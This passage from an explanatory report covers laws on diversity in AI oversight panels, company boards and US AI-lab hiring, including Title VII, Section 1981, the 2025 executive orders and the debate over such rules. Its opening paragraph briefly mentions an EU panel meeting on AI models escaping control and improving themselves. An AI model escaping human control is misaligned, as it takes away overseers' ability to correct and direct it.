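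None of these rules requires members to hold different views, so a panel from 37 countries could in principle agree on every question about AI risk. The EU panel has already had to consider some contentious questions, at a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control and AI improving itself. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires the membership of committees that advise federal agencies to be "fairly balanced" in points of view.

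### Company boards

Rules on the make-up of boards have fared very differently in the United States and the EU.

| Rule | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 | One to three women on the board of each listed company based in the state | State court struck it down in 2022 |
| California, 2020 | One to three directors from underrepresented ethnic groups or LGBT people | State court struck it down in 2022, and a federal court in 2023 |
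| Nasdaq stock exchange, 2021 | Two diverse directors at most companies, or an explanation, plus published figures | Federal appeals court struck it down in 2024 |
| EU directive, 2022 | Underrepresented sex holds 40% of non-executive seats or 33% of all seats by 30 June 2026 | In force |

The American courts gave different reasons. In the case about women directors, the judge found that California hadn't shown its law was needed to remedy specific discrimination. In the Nasdaq case, a nine-to-eight majority held that the federal securities regulator had no power to approve the rule. The majority didn't decide whether the rule was discriminatory. Companies can still publish the same figures by choice.

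If the California laws had survived, they would have applied to OpenAI and Anthropic once each company listed its shares. The EU directive is unlikely to affect them, because it covers large companies that have their registered office in the EU and shares listed on an EU market. The parent companies of the main American developers are registered in the United States, and OpenAI's Irish subsidiary isn't listed. Mistral, the leading French developer, still appears to be privately owned, so the directive doesn't seem to apply to any frontier developer at present. It would probably apply to Mistral if the company listed in Paris.

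### What American law forbids

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 staff to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held unanimously that members of a majority group don't have to meet a higher standard of proof than anyone else. Section 1981, an older law, forbids racial discrimination in contracts, so it can protect freelance raters as well as employees.

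The tie-break that the EU prescribes for its panel would be risky for an American employer. In 1989 a school board in Piscataway, New Jersey, had to lay off one of two equally qualified teachers. It kept the Black teacher and dismissed the white one to preserve diversity in the department. A federal appeals court ruled in 1996 that this violated Title VII.

In 1979 and 1987 the Supreme Court allowed a narrow exception for employers that give limited preferences to correct a "manifest imbalance" in jobs that had traditionally excluded a group. It has never overruled those decisions, though many lawyers doubt that today's court would repeat them. An AI laboratory would struggle to use the exception, because for skilled jobs courts compare the employer's staff with people who have the necessary skills, and women's share of new technical staff is about the same as their share of American AI doctorates.

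Only Congress can change Title VII, so President Trump's executive orders of January 2025 left it intact. One of them ended diversity programmes inside the federal government. Another revoked a 1965 order that required federal contractors to take affirmative action. It also requires contractors to certify that they run no diversity programme that breaks anti-discrimination law, and a false certificate can lead to triple damages. A judge blocked parts of the orders in February 2025, but an appeals court let the government enforce them from March and set aside the judge's ruling in February 2026. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI face the risk of such damages because the Defense Department awarded them contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025.

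### What a US developer can still do

A company can advertise more widely and recruit at more universities, as long as everyone can apply and it judges all applicants by the same standard. But in July 2025 the Justice Department warned organisations that receive federal money against choosing where to recruit based on a place's racial make-up, and against using criteria such as "lived experience" as a stand-in for race. The guidance isn't binding on courts, but it shows what the department might investigate.

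Choosing people for their expertise is legally much safer. A laboratory whose approvers are all physicists can look for a virologist, and one whose evaluators all came from rival laboratories can look for someone who learned to test elsewhere. Laboratories can also choose people for their beliefs about AI risk, since federal law doesn't generally protect political opinions in private employment. California restricts employers' control over employees' politics, which is another reason to ask candidates how they would interpret past test results rather than how they vote.

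Raters and red teams are harder to select. In the Google DeepMind experiment described earlier, members of a targeted group recognised hate speech more often than outsiders did. But a company that hired only Black testers to judge racist material could break Section 1981. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women, finding that it probably broke that law. A company could instead open the work to everyone, test applicants on indirect insults and coded references, and hire those who recognise them best. It could also require fluent Khmer for tests in Khmer, because the job depends on it.

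American law allows companies to ask staff for demographic details and publish the totals, although several large companies have stopped doing so. Lawyers may advise against it because someone who was turned down could use the figures in a lawsuit. A woman could point to a low share of women, and a man could point to a target for raising it.

Google DeepMind has more legal freedom in hiring at its London headquarters. Britain's Equality Act 2010 lets an employer prefer a candidate from an underrepresented group over an equally qualified one, provided it doesn't do so automatically.

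### The dispute over such rules

Opponents argue that these rules are themselves discrimination. They say that someone who loses a job because of race or sex has been wronged, whatever happened to other members of the same group. One of the 2025 orders describes the result as an "identity-based spoils system". Opponents also consider it a stereotype to assume that a woman or a Black engineer will bring a particular outlook. They think merit matters most when mistakes are dangerous, and that appointing a weaker biologist to make a committee look better does not make anyone safer.

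Supporters reply that hiring without such rules is often not based on merit, because people recommend former colleagues and see promise in applicants who resemble themselves. A group that starts out uniform therefore tends to stay that way. Supporters see a tie-break as a modest correction, because it never favours the less qualified candidate. They also argue that if nobody has to count who works at a company, it can exclude people for years without anyone being able to prove it.

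There is good evidence that some exclusion persists. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs to 108 large American companies. The contact rate was roughly 25%, and applicants with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. Some companies favoured men and others women, but the average difference between the sexes was close to zero. Hiring for research jobs at AI laboratories may be quite different.

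The evidence on merit is less clear. Norway required listed companies to fill 40% of board seats with women by 2008. Kenneth Ahern and Amy Dittmar (2012) found that the law reduced companies' value and that the new directors were younger and less experienced. B. Espen Eckbo and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the share prices and found no significant effect on value. Neither result would settle the argument about fairness, because opponents would still object to choosing directors by sex, and supporters to excluding women, whatever happened to profits.

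Both sides would need the same data to find out whether a laboratory discriminates against women or men, namely how many qualified men and women applied and how many of each received an offer.
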